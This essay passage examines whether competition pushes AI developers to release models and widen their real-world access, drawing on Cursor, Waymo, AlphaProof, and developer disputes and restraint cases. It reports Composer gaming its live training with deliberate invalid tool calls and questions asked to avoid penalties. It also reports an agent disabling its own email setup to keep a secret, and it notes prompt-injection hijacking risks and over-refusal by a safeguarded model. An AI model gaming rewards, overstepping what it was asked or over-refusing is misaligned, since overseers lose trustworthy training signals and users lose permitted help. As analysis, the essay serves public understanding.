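These figures come close to measuring what a developer loses by relying on simulation, at least for this kind of product. After Composer had learned what it could from artificial tasks, training with real users added a few percent. The gain is modest and comes from one comparison, but a company can repeat the process every day, which a rival that keeps its model away from users can't do.

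Live training also created new ways to cheat. Composer learned to make invalid tool requests deliberately, because Cursor discarded those examples and the model avoided a bad score. Later it began asking users questions to avoid risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Cursor fixed both problems. Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is a greater risk in live training but harder to get away with, because real users complain, whereas in simulation cheating just produces a higher score. That supports the case for gradual release, as long as the model can do nothing worse than inconvenience programmers.

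Cursor got a larger improvement from Tab, an earlier product that could barely act at all. Tab suggests the next piece of code, and the programmer accepts or ignores it. After training on these reactions, the model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. Tab is a tool AI, so its improvement came from users' reactions rather than from freedom to act. A developer could collect the same kind of feedback without giving a model internet access or control of machines.

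Simulating a website involves the problems of simulating both code and users. A developer can build a fake shop where an agent practices ordering shoes thousands of times without spending any money. The buttons and forms are easy to copy, but real shops redesign their pages, run out of stock and block automated visitors, and an agent that negotiates with a seller faces someone who wants something different. Practicing on live sites exposes the agent to all this, but its mistakes then cost money or bother strangers. For many tasks, a sensible developer with no interest in safety would still start with the fake shop.

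### Mathematics as a closed world

In formal mathematics, a simulation can be exact. A mathematician or an AI writes each statement and each step of a proof in a language such as Lean, and a small program checks whether every step follows from the rules. The AI proposes a step, the checker accepts or rejects it, and a completed proof earns a reward. There is no gap between practice and reality, because a proof that the checker accepts during training is just as valid afterward. (People still have to make sure that the formal statement means what they intended.)

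Google DeepMind's AlphaProof learned this way. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) reports that AlphaProof began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people and generated a hundred million more by interacting with the proof system. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2026 AI systems proved major results that mathematicians had long tried and failed to prove. Finding a proof doesn't require an AI to run an experiment, earn money or persuade anyone.

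These results are the best available counterexample to the claim that an AI must have access to the real world to be highly capable. They also show how a confined AI can do useful work, since people can check a proof without trusting the system that wrote it. With a business plan or a new drug, someone has to try it to find out whether it works.

### The case for experience

David Silver, who led AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, expect the most capable AI to learn mainly from its own experience. They argue that human data are running short in areas such as mathematics, coding and science, and that imitation cannot take a system far beyond what people already know. The Decoder, a technology news site, connects this to Sutton's earlier "bitter lesson" that systems that learn using huge amounts of computing power eventually beat those built on human intuition.

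Silver and Sutton imagine agents that learn over months or years from a continuous stream of events, as people do. The agents would pursue measurable results instead of a human judge's approval. A health assistant might learn from a user's heart rate and sleep, and a science agent from the measured strength of a new material. A human judge can reward only ideas that already look good, so a system trained on such judgments may never find better ideas that the judge doesn't appreciate. Silver has since left Google DeepMind to start a company, Ineffable Intelligence. The blog post *Era of Experience* (2026) puts its initial funding at about $1 billion.

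Experience need not come from the real world, however. Crouse (2025), in *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?*, notes that Silver and Sutton's essay builds on AlphaProof, which practiced entirely inside a formal system. To that extent Silver and Sutton, like Gwern, argue for learning by acting, not for leaving the simulator. But they do think simulation has a limit. In their history, the game-playing programs of the 2010s mastered closed problems with one precisely defined reward, but the method did not carry over to open-ended problems where people want many things that are hard to define.

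Silver and Sutton also note that learning from real experience can be slow. However fast an AI thinks, it has to wait for a drug trial or a building project to finish, and they suggest that this could act as a natural brake on AI's self-improvement. A developer with a good simulator can avoid these delays during training, which gives it a competitive reason to keep training in simulation.

### Is the world too big to simulate?

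Sutton and the computer scientist Khurram Javed give a more general reason to doubt that training in advance is enough. Under their "big world hypothesis", the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it, so no agent can learn the best response to everything beforehand. Agents have to rely on approximations and keep adjusting them to their current situation.

A simulator runs on computers that are a tiny part of the world, so it must leave nearly everything out. Other agents are especially hard to simulate. A perfect simulation of the stock market would have to include every rival's trading programs, some of which run on computers as large as the simulator's own. The rivals would also change their programs once they noticed a new competitor. More computing power doesn't solve this problem if everyone else gets it too.

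A simulator only has to include what matters for the task. One used to teach a robot to hang up a mug can leave out most of the world, and Dai and colleagues' policies handled real mugs that had never appeared in training. The big world argument is therefore weak for tasks like this one, which few things affect, and strong for tasks where almost anything might matter.

Generated worlds may let developers simulate a wider range of situations. In February 2026, Waymo (2026) introduced a world model based on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind system that generates interactive 3D environments. Because Genie 3 was trained on an enormous collection of videos, engineers could request scenes that Waymo's cars had never recorded, including a tornado, a flooded street and an elephant in the road. Waymo's model generates both camera images and matching readings from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with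 lasers.

The newsletter Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence* argues that accurate simulation requires a lot of real-world data. The videos used to train Genie 3 are an example. A simulation can also look realistic without being correct, and developers may be least able to check the situations they most want to practice. Waymo can compare an ordinary simulated street with its recordings, but it has few or no recordings of its cars meeting elephants, so it can't easily tell whether a simulated elephant behaves like a real one.

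World models have another weakness for safety testing, which is that an AI searching hard for a high score in a learned simulation may find and exploit errors in the simulation's predictions. In ordinary training this wastes time, and engineers discover the mistake when the robot fails. Engineers testing whether a powerful AI is safe to release would want to discover the mistake before releasing it.

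### Simulated, but not sealed

These projects all used data or models from the outside world, so their results don't show what developers would give up by training an AI in Chalmers's leakproof world. MolmoBot was trained without data from real robots, but its developers built it on a model that had already learned from huge numbers of images and texts made by people. They found that it handled familiar and unfamiliar kinds of objects about equally well, and suggested that this earlier training might be the reason. Dai and colleagues' generators copied objects from the internet. Waymo trains part of its driving system with Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, and Cursor built Composer on an existing open-source model. AlphaProof started from human proofs.

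All of these systems practiced in simulations that already contained a good deal of information about the real world. Chalmers wanted to keep that information out. Without it, simulated training would probably produce much worse results, because the robot would have to learn what a mug is as well as how to hang it up.

The best-known exception is AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo, which reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi from the rules alone, without studying human games. The rules of chess contain almost no information about people, but learning only from them also left AlphaZero unable to do anything useful outside the game. No one has built a general-purpose AI by this method, so the disadvantage of training one in a sealed world is unknown and may be very large.

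### The cost of staying inside

Training an AI in simulation has different drawbacks from keeping it there permanently, and most of the measurements concern training. The table lists rough judgments of both sets of drawbacks for several kinds of work.

| Work | Cost of training in simulation | Cost of never leaving |
|--|--|--|
| Formal proofs | Close to none | Small, because people can take out a proof and check it |
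| Writing code | Small, mostly from misjudging users | Moderate, because people must move the code and test it |
| Handling rigid objects | Often negative, because simulated practice is cheaper | Total for a robot that someone wants to use |
| Driving | Moderate to large, by Waymo's account | Total |
| Cloth, liquids and delicate contact | Large at present | Total |
| Trading and negotiation | Probably large, because other people adapt | Nearly total, except for advice |

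The disadvantages of training in simulation are small where the rules are exact or an easy test can expose mistakes, and large where the result depends on people, markets or complicated physical contact. The objection's first premise is mostly wrong about training for the rows on proofs, code and rigid objects. Developers in these fields choose simulation even when containment is not a concern, and a competitor that refused to use it would fall behind.

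The premise is much stronger for using AI than for training it. A robotaxi earns no fares in a simulator, however well it drives, and a household robot can't wash anyone's dishes there. Competition can therefore push a developer to do most of the training in simulation and then move the product into the real world as soon as it works, which is when developers are supposed to wait under Chalmers's plan.

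How much a developer loses by waiting to deploy a system depends on what the system can do in the meantime. A mathematics system can go on producing proofs. In a single week, Cursor could miss more than thirty rounds of live training, and Waymo would miss out on records from millions of miles of driving. Either company would lose more if a rival used that week to improve its own system, even if both systems had been equally good when they left training.

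## What developers released, and what it earned them

When OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, it could only exchange text with its user. It couldn't look anything up, and its training data ended in 2021. Within three years, the leading developers had given their models the ability to search the live web, connect to other companies' apps, run code, control a computer and buy things. The objection from competition predicts this, but so do other explanations.

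### From text to action

On February 7, 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot with access to the live web to its search engine, Bing, using an OpenAI model. Rivalry with Google was plainly part of the reason. Google had announced its own chatbot, Bard, the day before, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge he wanted people to know that "we made them dance".

Six weeks later, OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) introduced a web browser, a tool for running code and connections to services such as Expedia, Instacart and Zapier. OpenAI compared plugins to "eyes and ears" for a language model and warned of "significant new risks". Its testers had found that plugins without safeguards could send fraudulent emails, get around safety restrictions and misuse the information they received. OpenAI said it was going ahead because users had been asking for plugins since ChatGPT came out,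 plugins made the model more useful, and a gradual release would let the company study the risks in practice. It also cited its own research suggesting that models with tools would have a much greater economic impact than models without them.

The first versions were still partly confined. The browser could read web pages but not submit forms, and the code tool ran behind a firewall with no internet connection. OpenAI acknowledged that cutting off the internet made the code tool less useful, but called this "the right initial tradeoff". Two years later, on May 16, 2025, it launched Codex, a programming agent that also had no internet access while it worked. Eighteen days after that, OpenAI let users turn access on, while warning that malicious instructions on a web page could hijack the agent or make it leak code.

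Anthropic went further on October 22, 2024, with *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku*. Its model, Claude, could now view screenshots, move the cursor, click and type. Until then, developers had mostly built special environments and tools for their models, but Claude could try to use almost any program that a person could.

Anthropic kept Claude off the internet during training for safety reasons. In *Developing a computer use model*, the company reported that Claude practiced on a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, and generalized surprisingly quickly. Claude scored 14.9 percent on OSWorld, a test of computer skills, while the next-best model of its kind scored 7.7 percent and people usually score 70 to 75. Anthropic described computer use mainly as a way for a model to apply existing skills. If that is right, Anthropic lost little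 by restricting Claude during training, and lifting the restrictions increased its usefulness more than its intelligence.

Anthropic warned that hidden instructions on a screen could make Claude act against its user's wishes. But it thought it was "likely better to introduce computer use now", before its models became capable enough to cause a catastrophe, which is the argument for gradual release.

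OpenAI introduced purchasing in stages. In January 2025, its Operator agent, which controls a web browser, could fill an online grocery cart, but the user had to take over to pay. That September, OpenAI began letting Americans buy from Etsy sellers without leaving ChatGPT, but they had to confirm each order.

Other agents ran for days with little supervision. In *Import AI 447*, Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes an experiment in which 20 researchers tried to mislead agents that had email, chat accounts and unrestricted use of their own virtual machines. One agent, asked to keep a secret, disabled its own email setup because it couldn't delete an individual message. Two others sent each other pointless messages for at least nine days. Clark also describes robots already working at San Francisco startups, where Physical Intelligence's software helps them fold laundry and pack online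 orders. Remote workers still step in when the laundry robots have trouble.

The table compares launches by four large companies, using the dates of their own announcements and counting limited trials as launches. Startups and hobbyists sometimes launched earlier.

| New form of access | First of the four | How long the others took |
|--|--|--|
| Live web search | Microsoft, February 7, 2023 | Google and OpenAI 6 weeks, Anthropic 25 months |
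| Other companies' apps | OpenAI, March 23, 2023 | Anthropic about 1 week |
| Running code in a chat | OpenAI, March 23, 2023 | Google 11 weeks, Anthropic 19 months |
| Control of a computer or browser | Anthropic, October 22, 2024 | Google 7 weeks, OpenAI 13 weeks |
| Programming agent run from the command line | Anthropic, February 24, 2025 | OpenAI 7 weeks, Google 17 weeks |

### What the dates can prove

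One week after OpenAI introduced plugins, Anthropic connected its model to Zapier, a service that links more than 5,000 apps. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #1* described it as likely that the plugins had put pressure on Anthropic. But Zapier was also one of OpenAI's launch partners and had its own reasons to work with both companies. Anthropic could have brought an announcement forward within a week, but it would hardly have had time to conceive, build and test a new product.

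Gaps of a few months are even harder to interpret. If *n* companies each finish a product at a random moment within a period of length *T*, the average gap between one finisher and the next is

*T*/(*n* + 1).

Google and OpenAI released computer-use tools 7 and 13 weeks after Anthropic, but these dates could have arisen even if the companies had ignored one another. If three companies each released a product independently and at random within the same six months, the second and third would trail the first by an average of about 6½ and 13 weeks. The six-month period is invented, but it is reasonable to suppose that the companies' models became good enough at about the same time, since they rely on similar research and hardware.

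The long gaps suggest that not every release forces a quick response. Anthropic sold Claude without live web search for two years after ChatGPT had it. OpenAI also switched off ChatGPT's browser in July 2023 because it sometimes displayed paywalled text, and did not restore it until late September, although Microsoft and Google offered live search throughout. A company will apparently accept a disadvantage for a few months when it has a legal or commercial reason to.

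Customer demand would also have led developers to widen access, even without competition. A traveler will pay more for an assistant that books a flight than for one that only suggests it. OpenAI said many outside developers were already experimenting with ideas similar to plugins. A week after the plugin announcement, a programmer published Auto-GPT, a free program that let OpenAI's models pursue a goal step by step and search the web along the way. Even if OpenAI had been the only supplier, customers would still have connected its models to the internet themselves.

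Competition can still affect when a company releases a product and how much testing it does first. Launch dates alone can't show this, because they don't show when the company originally planned to launch or what tests it intended to run. Private documents and candid remarks are better evidence. Nadella's comment is a candid remark, but it concerns a single product and comes from an executive who was enjoying a rival's discomfort. Public announcements reveal less about motives, because a company has little to gain by admitting that it hurried. Neither OpenAI's plugins post nor Anthropic's post on computer use gives a rival's plans as a reason.

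### Revenue

Wider access did not benefit developers at first. Willison (2023), a programmer who writes about AI, noted that OpenAI's Sam Altman had reportedly conceded that plugins lacked product-market fit, meaning too few people wanted them. Willison used the browser and the code tool every day but hadn't found an outside company's plugin worth keeping. The code tool had no internet connection, which made it the most confined of these features. OpenAI shut down the plugin system in 2024.

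In February 2026, Anthropic announced that its revenue was running at $14 billion a year. Its programming agent, Claude Code, brought in more than $2.5 billion of that, or about 18 percent. Agents as a whole probably accounted for a larger share, because other companies build agents on Claude and pay Anthropic for each use.

Anthropic's run-rate revenue, which projects recent revenue over a full year, had reached about $81 billion by October 31, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). TMTPost's *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元* (2026) adds that the rate rose by $10 billion in a month and that 11,900 customers were each paying more than $100,000 a year. Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO*, reported revenue of $17 billion for July through September. That was more than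 twelve times the revenue a year earlier, according to figures in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's revenue surged 1,127% year over year in Q3 2026* (2026).

This growth came after Claude had gained web search, computer use and a programming agent, but the models also became much more intelligent over the same period. Totals like these don't show how much customers pay for intelligence and how much for access. The difference matters a great deal to the objection from competition, because a confined system could offer the intelligence but not the access.

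Anthropic's spending commitments make it hard for the company to keep its best product in a simulation for a year, even if no rival is close behind. It still had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter. EconoTimes reports $900.9 billion in commitments, nearly all for computing, with $451.6 billion due by the end of 2030. That averages more than $100 billion a year, above the company's current revenue run rate. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) highlights a warning in the same filing that growth may slow sharply.

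Investors seem to reward speed too. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and other leading developers called for slower progress, and AI stocks fell that week. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin, a former Treasury official, says that the companies seem to see their position as a prisoner's dilemma and that the market's reaction gives them a strong incentive not to slow down. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars. Even so, Altman said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's offering.

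### When customers choose something else

Revenue does not always follow the highest scores. In March 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took first place on LMArena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. OpenAI's ChatGPT remained by far the most popular chatbot, and OpenAI reported in June that its annualized revenue had reached $10 billion, up from about $5.5 billion in December.

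Habit and a familiar name can keep customers loyal to a developer whose model no longer ranks first. Such a developer could probably test for a few extra weeks without losing many customers.

Rankings may also measure usefulness poorly. If customers pay for useful work rather than scores, ChatGPT's success could still fit the claim that rewards go to the more capable or useful system. But "useful" could then just mean "whatever sells", which would make the claim true by definition.

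Cheaper Chinese models are better evidence against the claim. Several Chinese developers publish models with open weights, which anyone can download and run. In October 2025 Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said his company relied heavily on one of them, Alibaba's Qwen, because it was good, fast and cheap. Airbnb also used OpenAI's latest models, but little in its products, because others were faster and cheaper. The Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones, but they are easy to customize and good enough for many jobs. Once a model can do a task reliably, a customer may have no reason to pay for a better one.

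A developer that fell behind because it spent six months on testing could therefore still find buyers if it cut its prices, though it would probably earn less. Companies can run an open-weight model on their own machines without paying its developer, so wide adoption may bring the developer influence but little revenue.

But these models don't show that customers will accept confinement. The developer of an open-weight model gives up control over it, and anyone who downloads the model can connect it to the internet, a bank account or a robot. Customers have accepted somewhat less intelligent models in return for lower prices and more freedom in how they use them. A confined system gives them less freedom, so it would have to compete on price or trustworthiness.

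### Pay and prestige

Researchers can earn very large sums for making models more capable. In 2025 Altman complained that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. The New York Times reported that one 24-year-old researcher accepted a package from Meta worth about $250 million over four years. Such offers give researchers a personal reason to work on capability. But Meta was trying to catch up at the time, so its offers don't show that the leading developer gets the best staff.

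Movement between companies is also hard to interpret. The investment firm SignalFire found in its *State of Talent Report* (2025) that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way. Anthropic had strong models, but it was also growing quickly and had a reputation for caution, so some engineers may have joined to work on the best systems and others to work on the safest. Concern about safety can also drive people away from a leading company. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left Anthropic, warned publicly that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

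Developers care enough about rankings to bend the rules. In April 2025, Meta entered a special version of its Llama 4 model in LMArena, where it ranked second. The version Meta released to the public later ranked 32nd. When Anthropic announced computer use, it gave the next-best model's score alongside its own model's, even though both were far below human level.

Little of this prestige depends on access to the real world. LMArena's voters judge conversation, which a model can provide without an internet connection. The mathematical proofs that brought AI developers so much attention in 2026 did not require real-world access either. A developer that mainly wanted to be admired for its model's intelligence could keep the model confined and publish its results. Earning money depends far more on whether customers can use the system to do work.

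### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Governments can reward developers with contracts and influence, and the United States has also punished one for restricting how its AI could be used. In July 2025, Anthropic won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The military was already using a special version of Claude. Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use it for analyzing foreign intelligence and conducting offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California notes that the department had given Anthropic a top-secret clearance while these limits were in force.

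In the fall of 2025, the department told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI could do. On February 24, 2026, the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to agree. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. If Anthropic refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk, and so a danger to national security, or treat it as essential to national security and use an emergency law to force it to supply Claude without limits.

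Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do business with the company, even on work unrelated to defense.

OpenAI reached an agreement with the department the same day. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes a clause allowing "all lawful purposes" and lists three uses that OpenAI ruled out: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI would run the models on cloud servers behind its own safety software, with its engineers involved. It argued that these technical controls protected the public better than Anthropic's contract had.

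OpenAI's limit on weapons is narrower than it first appears, because the contract stops the AI from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* similarly judged that Altman's public commitment did not go as far as Anthropic's ban and stayed close to existing Pentagon policy. OpenAI replied that fully autonomous weapons would need a model running on the weapon itself, which a cloud-only agreement excludes. It also opposed the punishment of Anthropic and asked the government to offer every developer the same terms.

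Hegseth had leverage because other suppliers were available, as the objection from competition predicts. One company's refusal did not stop the military from getting advanced AI. But the replacement also came with restrictions, and a customer, not OpenAI, pushed to loosen them.

Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank close to the administration, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that the military faces operational uncertainty when a vendor keeps control over lawful uses of essential technology. A military might reasonably worry about this even if no other country had AI, so a customer can want fewer restrictions without being in a race. Anthropic answered that its limits were purely contractual. It said it could not see how the military used Claude, and could not change the model or shut it down once the military had it.

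Some of the harm to Anthropic was immediate. A partner that had been paying it millions of dollars a year switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about the ban. The company estimated that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026.

Two courts have since ruled on separate designations of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, made under different laws. On August 27, 2026, the federal court in California ruled for Anthropic on the first, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for publicly criticizing it, denied it due process and gone beyond what the law allowed. On September 25, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*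 (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the 2018 procurement law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law covered deliberate sabotage, not an honest contractor openly enforcing its terms.

The second designation therefore still keeps Claude out of the department's supply chain. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that the company argues the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. The court had not decided whether to rehear the case by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s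 Case Next?* that it would.

The two courts also disagreed about the government's motive. The appeals court concluded that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term. If so, any other supplier that keeps a restriction the military dislikes runs the same risk, as Henderson warned. The California court attributed the exclusion to Anthropic's public criticism. It pointed out that the department kept negotiating after it had signed the designation, and that one official wrote on March 4 that "we are very close here". If that court is right, a quieter company might have kept the same limits and lost only a contract.

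The dispute concerned what the military could do with a system it already had, so it isn't a direct test of keeping an AI in a simulated world. But it suggests that a very capable system gives its developer some protection. In April, officials met Amodei to discuss using Mythos, a stronger model that Anthropic offered only to selected organizations, and news reports said the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to deploy it. Anthropic's revenue kept growing rapidly through the summer. However, the California court had suspended the wider ban on March 26, a month after it began, so nobody knows how much business Anthropic would have lost if the ban had lasted.

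## Developers that held a system back

Besides limiting what customers may do with a model, as Anthropic did with the Pentagon, developers have kept working systems from the public, removed dangerous skills before a release, or kept quiet about what their models discovered. Six cases from 2019 to 2026 give some idea of how well such decisions hold up under competition. They help test the premises that developers follow rewards and that one developer's restraint does not bind the others. They reveal little about whether confinement makes an AI weaker, because none involved a sealed simulated world.

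### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write realistic paragraphs, but released only a small version. The company withheld the full model because it feared people would use the model to produce fake news, spam and disinformation. MIT Technology Review reported that some AI researchers considered this a smart precaution and others a publicity stunt. OpenAI had no commercial product at the time, so it gave up little by waiting.

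In May OpenAI switched to what it called a staged release of GPT-2, publishing larger and larger versions while it watched for misuse. By August it had released a version half the size of the full one. It planned to publish the rest within a few months, unless a partner's findings or malicious use of the latest version gave it reason not to. Meanwhile other groups replicated GPT-2, and some published larger models.

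OpenAI released the full model on November 5, just under nine months after the announcement. The Verge's *OpenAI has published the text-generating AI it said was too dangerous* (2019) reports that the company had seen "no strong evidence of misuse". OpenAI said it kept to its schedule, even though larger models were already available, to give other developers a complete example of a staged release.

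By this account, rivals made further delay nearly pointless, because a spammer who wanted a text generator could already have used somebody else's. They did not force the release, however. The GPT-2 case is therefore good evidence that one developer's restraint doesn't stop others from releasing similar systems, but it does little to show that developers abandon restraint for gain.

### LaMDA and Bard

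Google had a working chatbot about two years before the public could use one. According to Search Engine Land's *Why a Google search revolution never happened*, which draws on reporting by The Wall Street Journal, executives feared that releasing it could damage the company's reputation and its search advertising business, worth more than $200 billion. Google also withheld the chatbot's successor, LaMDA, from general use.

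In December 2022, days after ChatGPT appeared, Google's staff asked at a company meeting whether Google had missed its chance. The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT* reports that the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and the head of AI, Jeff Dean, defended the company's delay in releasing its own chatbot. They said a chatbot could give convincing but wrong answers, and that a company of Google's size faced more "reputational risk" than a startup.

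The delay had harmed Google little while nobody else offered a popular chatbot. ChatGPT threatened Google's search business, and within a month of the launch Google's management had declared a "code red". Fortune (2023) reported on February 1 that Google had since told one of its AI teams, in an internal memo, to "prioritize working on a response to ChatGPT". Five days later Google announced Bard, a chatbot powered by LaMDA. Google released it first to selected testers and then to the public in March, sixteen weeks after ChatGPT's launch.

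The memo shows that Google was reacting to a rival, which makes this the clearest case of competition ending a restriction. Google already had the technology, and its executives had just explained why they were holding it back. In March, chatbots still had the known problem of confidently making things up. Search Engine Land judges that the rushed debut hurt Google's reputation, the harm the executives had hoped to avoid.

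Google had always been cautious partly for commercial reasons. It held LaMDA back when a release seemed likely to hurt its business, then released Bard once waiting seemed likely to do more harm to the business. A developer that held a system back out of fear for other people's safety might have waited longer, but this case provides no evidence either way.

### Safe Superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, tried to avoid competitive pressure by having no product. In June 2024 he founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross, who had led AI work at Apple, and the researcher Daniel Levy. According to *Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI after mutinying against Sam Altman* (Hetzner, 2024), Sutskever told Bloomberg that safe superintelligence would be the company's first product and that it would do nothing else before building it, which would keep it out of a competitive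 rat race.

The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Sutskever raises $2 billion for AI startup with no product* reports that Sutskever's startup reached a valuation of $32 billion without selling anything. Investors can evidently reward developers who release nothing, at least if one of the developers is a famous scientist and the investors expect an enormous payoff later.

A company without customers has far less to spend. Safe Superintelligence has raised about $3 billion, while Anthropic took in more than five times that in revenue in a single quarter of 2026. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, has argued that the gap in research resources is smaller than it looks, because his rivals use much of their computing power to serve customers and many of their staff to build product features.

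Competitors also wanted the company's people. Gross left for Meta in June 2025, and Sutskever took over as chief executive. Sutskever told staff and investors that the company would stay independent despite interest from potential buyers, according to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says, "We have the compute, we have the team"*. There is no public evidence that Gross left because the company had no product.

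In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever still saw merit in his company's original plan of going straight to superintelligence, away from the market, but he now put more weight on releasing AI gradually. He said that people find it hard to imagine very powerful AI until they see it, and that engineers made aircraft and the Linux operating system more reliable by correcting failures that occurred in use. He also thought the company might change its plan if superintelligence took a long time.

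Sutskever made these arguments for gradual release before he had anything to sell, which makes it less likely that he was excusing a launch. As of April 2026, the company still had no product and employed about 20 people, according to a company profile, *Safe Superintelligence*. The plan had lasted 22 months by then. This is a weak test of restraint because nobody outside the company knows whether it has built a system that customers would want.

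### Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced its most capable model so far, Claude Mythos Preview, but did not put it on general sale. The model had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*, explains that the company wanted to give the software industry time to prepare, and says the restriction sounded necessary to him. Anthropic gave access to Project Glasswing, a group whose dozen founding members included Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to about 40 other organizations.

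Anthropic still earned money from the model. Partners paid $25 per million input tokens (pieces of text) and $125 per million output tokens, five times the price of Anthropic's best generally available model, according to Claude Fast's *Claude Mythos Preview*. Approved customers could also use it through Amazon's cloud service. Anthropic gave up sales to everybody else, and nobody has published an estimate of their value. It may also have gained publicity by holding back a model supposedly too dangerous to sell. Critics had suspected OpenAI of seeking publicity in the same way with GPT-2, but the evidence of danger was much stronger for Anthropic's model.

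Rivals kept improving their models. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that open-weight models were matching the hacking ability of the best closed models four to seven months after the closed models came out, down from the six to ten months it had measured through most of 2025. Import AI (2026) notes that the gap was longer for extended, multi-step attacks. Counting from April 7, the four-to-seven-month estimate implies that an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview's hacking ability between August and early November.

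In July the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3 and claimed that it was competitive with Anthropic's best widely available model, mostly at coding. The Decoder reported that K3 trailed the leading American models by a wide margin when the British institute and its American counterpart tested it on exploiting software flaws. Anthropic therefore seems to have kept its lead longer in the skill it was restricting than in programming.

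OpenAI also held back after Anthropic did, rather than selling the same skills to everyone. In September it judged that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability. It prepared to release the model broadly but at first limited its strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The objection from competition depends on the threat of an unrestricted rival, and the competitor best able to become one did not.

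Anthropic said in April that it did not plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available, but that it hoped eventually to offer models of the same class at scale. By June it had two versions of a successor. Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted partners, while Fable 5 was for general use and had safeguards that block or limit its performance in risky areas such as hacking and biology.

The American government then imposed a much stricter limit. Anthropic took both models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline in June to comply with an export-control directive, although it thought the government's security concerns did not justify the directive. UNB reported that executives and experts, including some from Adobe and Nvidia, signed a letter arguing that the restrictions would help America's adversaries. The government later let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a group of American organizations,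 and by mid-July Fable 5 was widely available.

Anthropic has kept this arrangement through later versions while making it less restrictive. In September, after customers complained that the model refused legitimate requests, it reduced how often its safeguards interfered, including by 85 percent for medical and biology questions. The change could reflect commercial pressure, more accurate safeguards, or both. Vetted security teams and life scientists can now apply for access to Mythos 5.2, which costs about two-thirds less than Mythos Preview did.

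The current models Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 give a rare measurement of how much safeguards lower performance. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that they are the same underlying model, and that where it lists scores for both, the difference comes from tasks in which Fable's safeguards intervene. On a test of scientific research, Fable scored 74.6 percent and Mythos 75.3. A drop of less than a point gives most customers little reason to switch to a competitor, but the safeguards are far more limiting for someone who needs the skills they block.

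### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot cannot vet the users of its open-weight models in this way. Instead, it removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced on October 23, 2026. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company noticed the model's hacking ability rising steadily as training continued. It traced the rise to security-related text in the general training data and to security exercises in the later reinforcement learning. It cut both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

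Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts. Both models tried to exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the core of the Linux operating system, with up to three attempts at each flaw.

| Model | Flaws exploited |
|--|--|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
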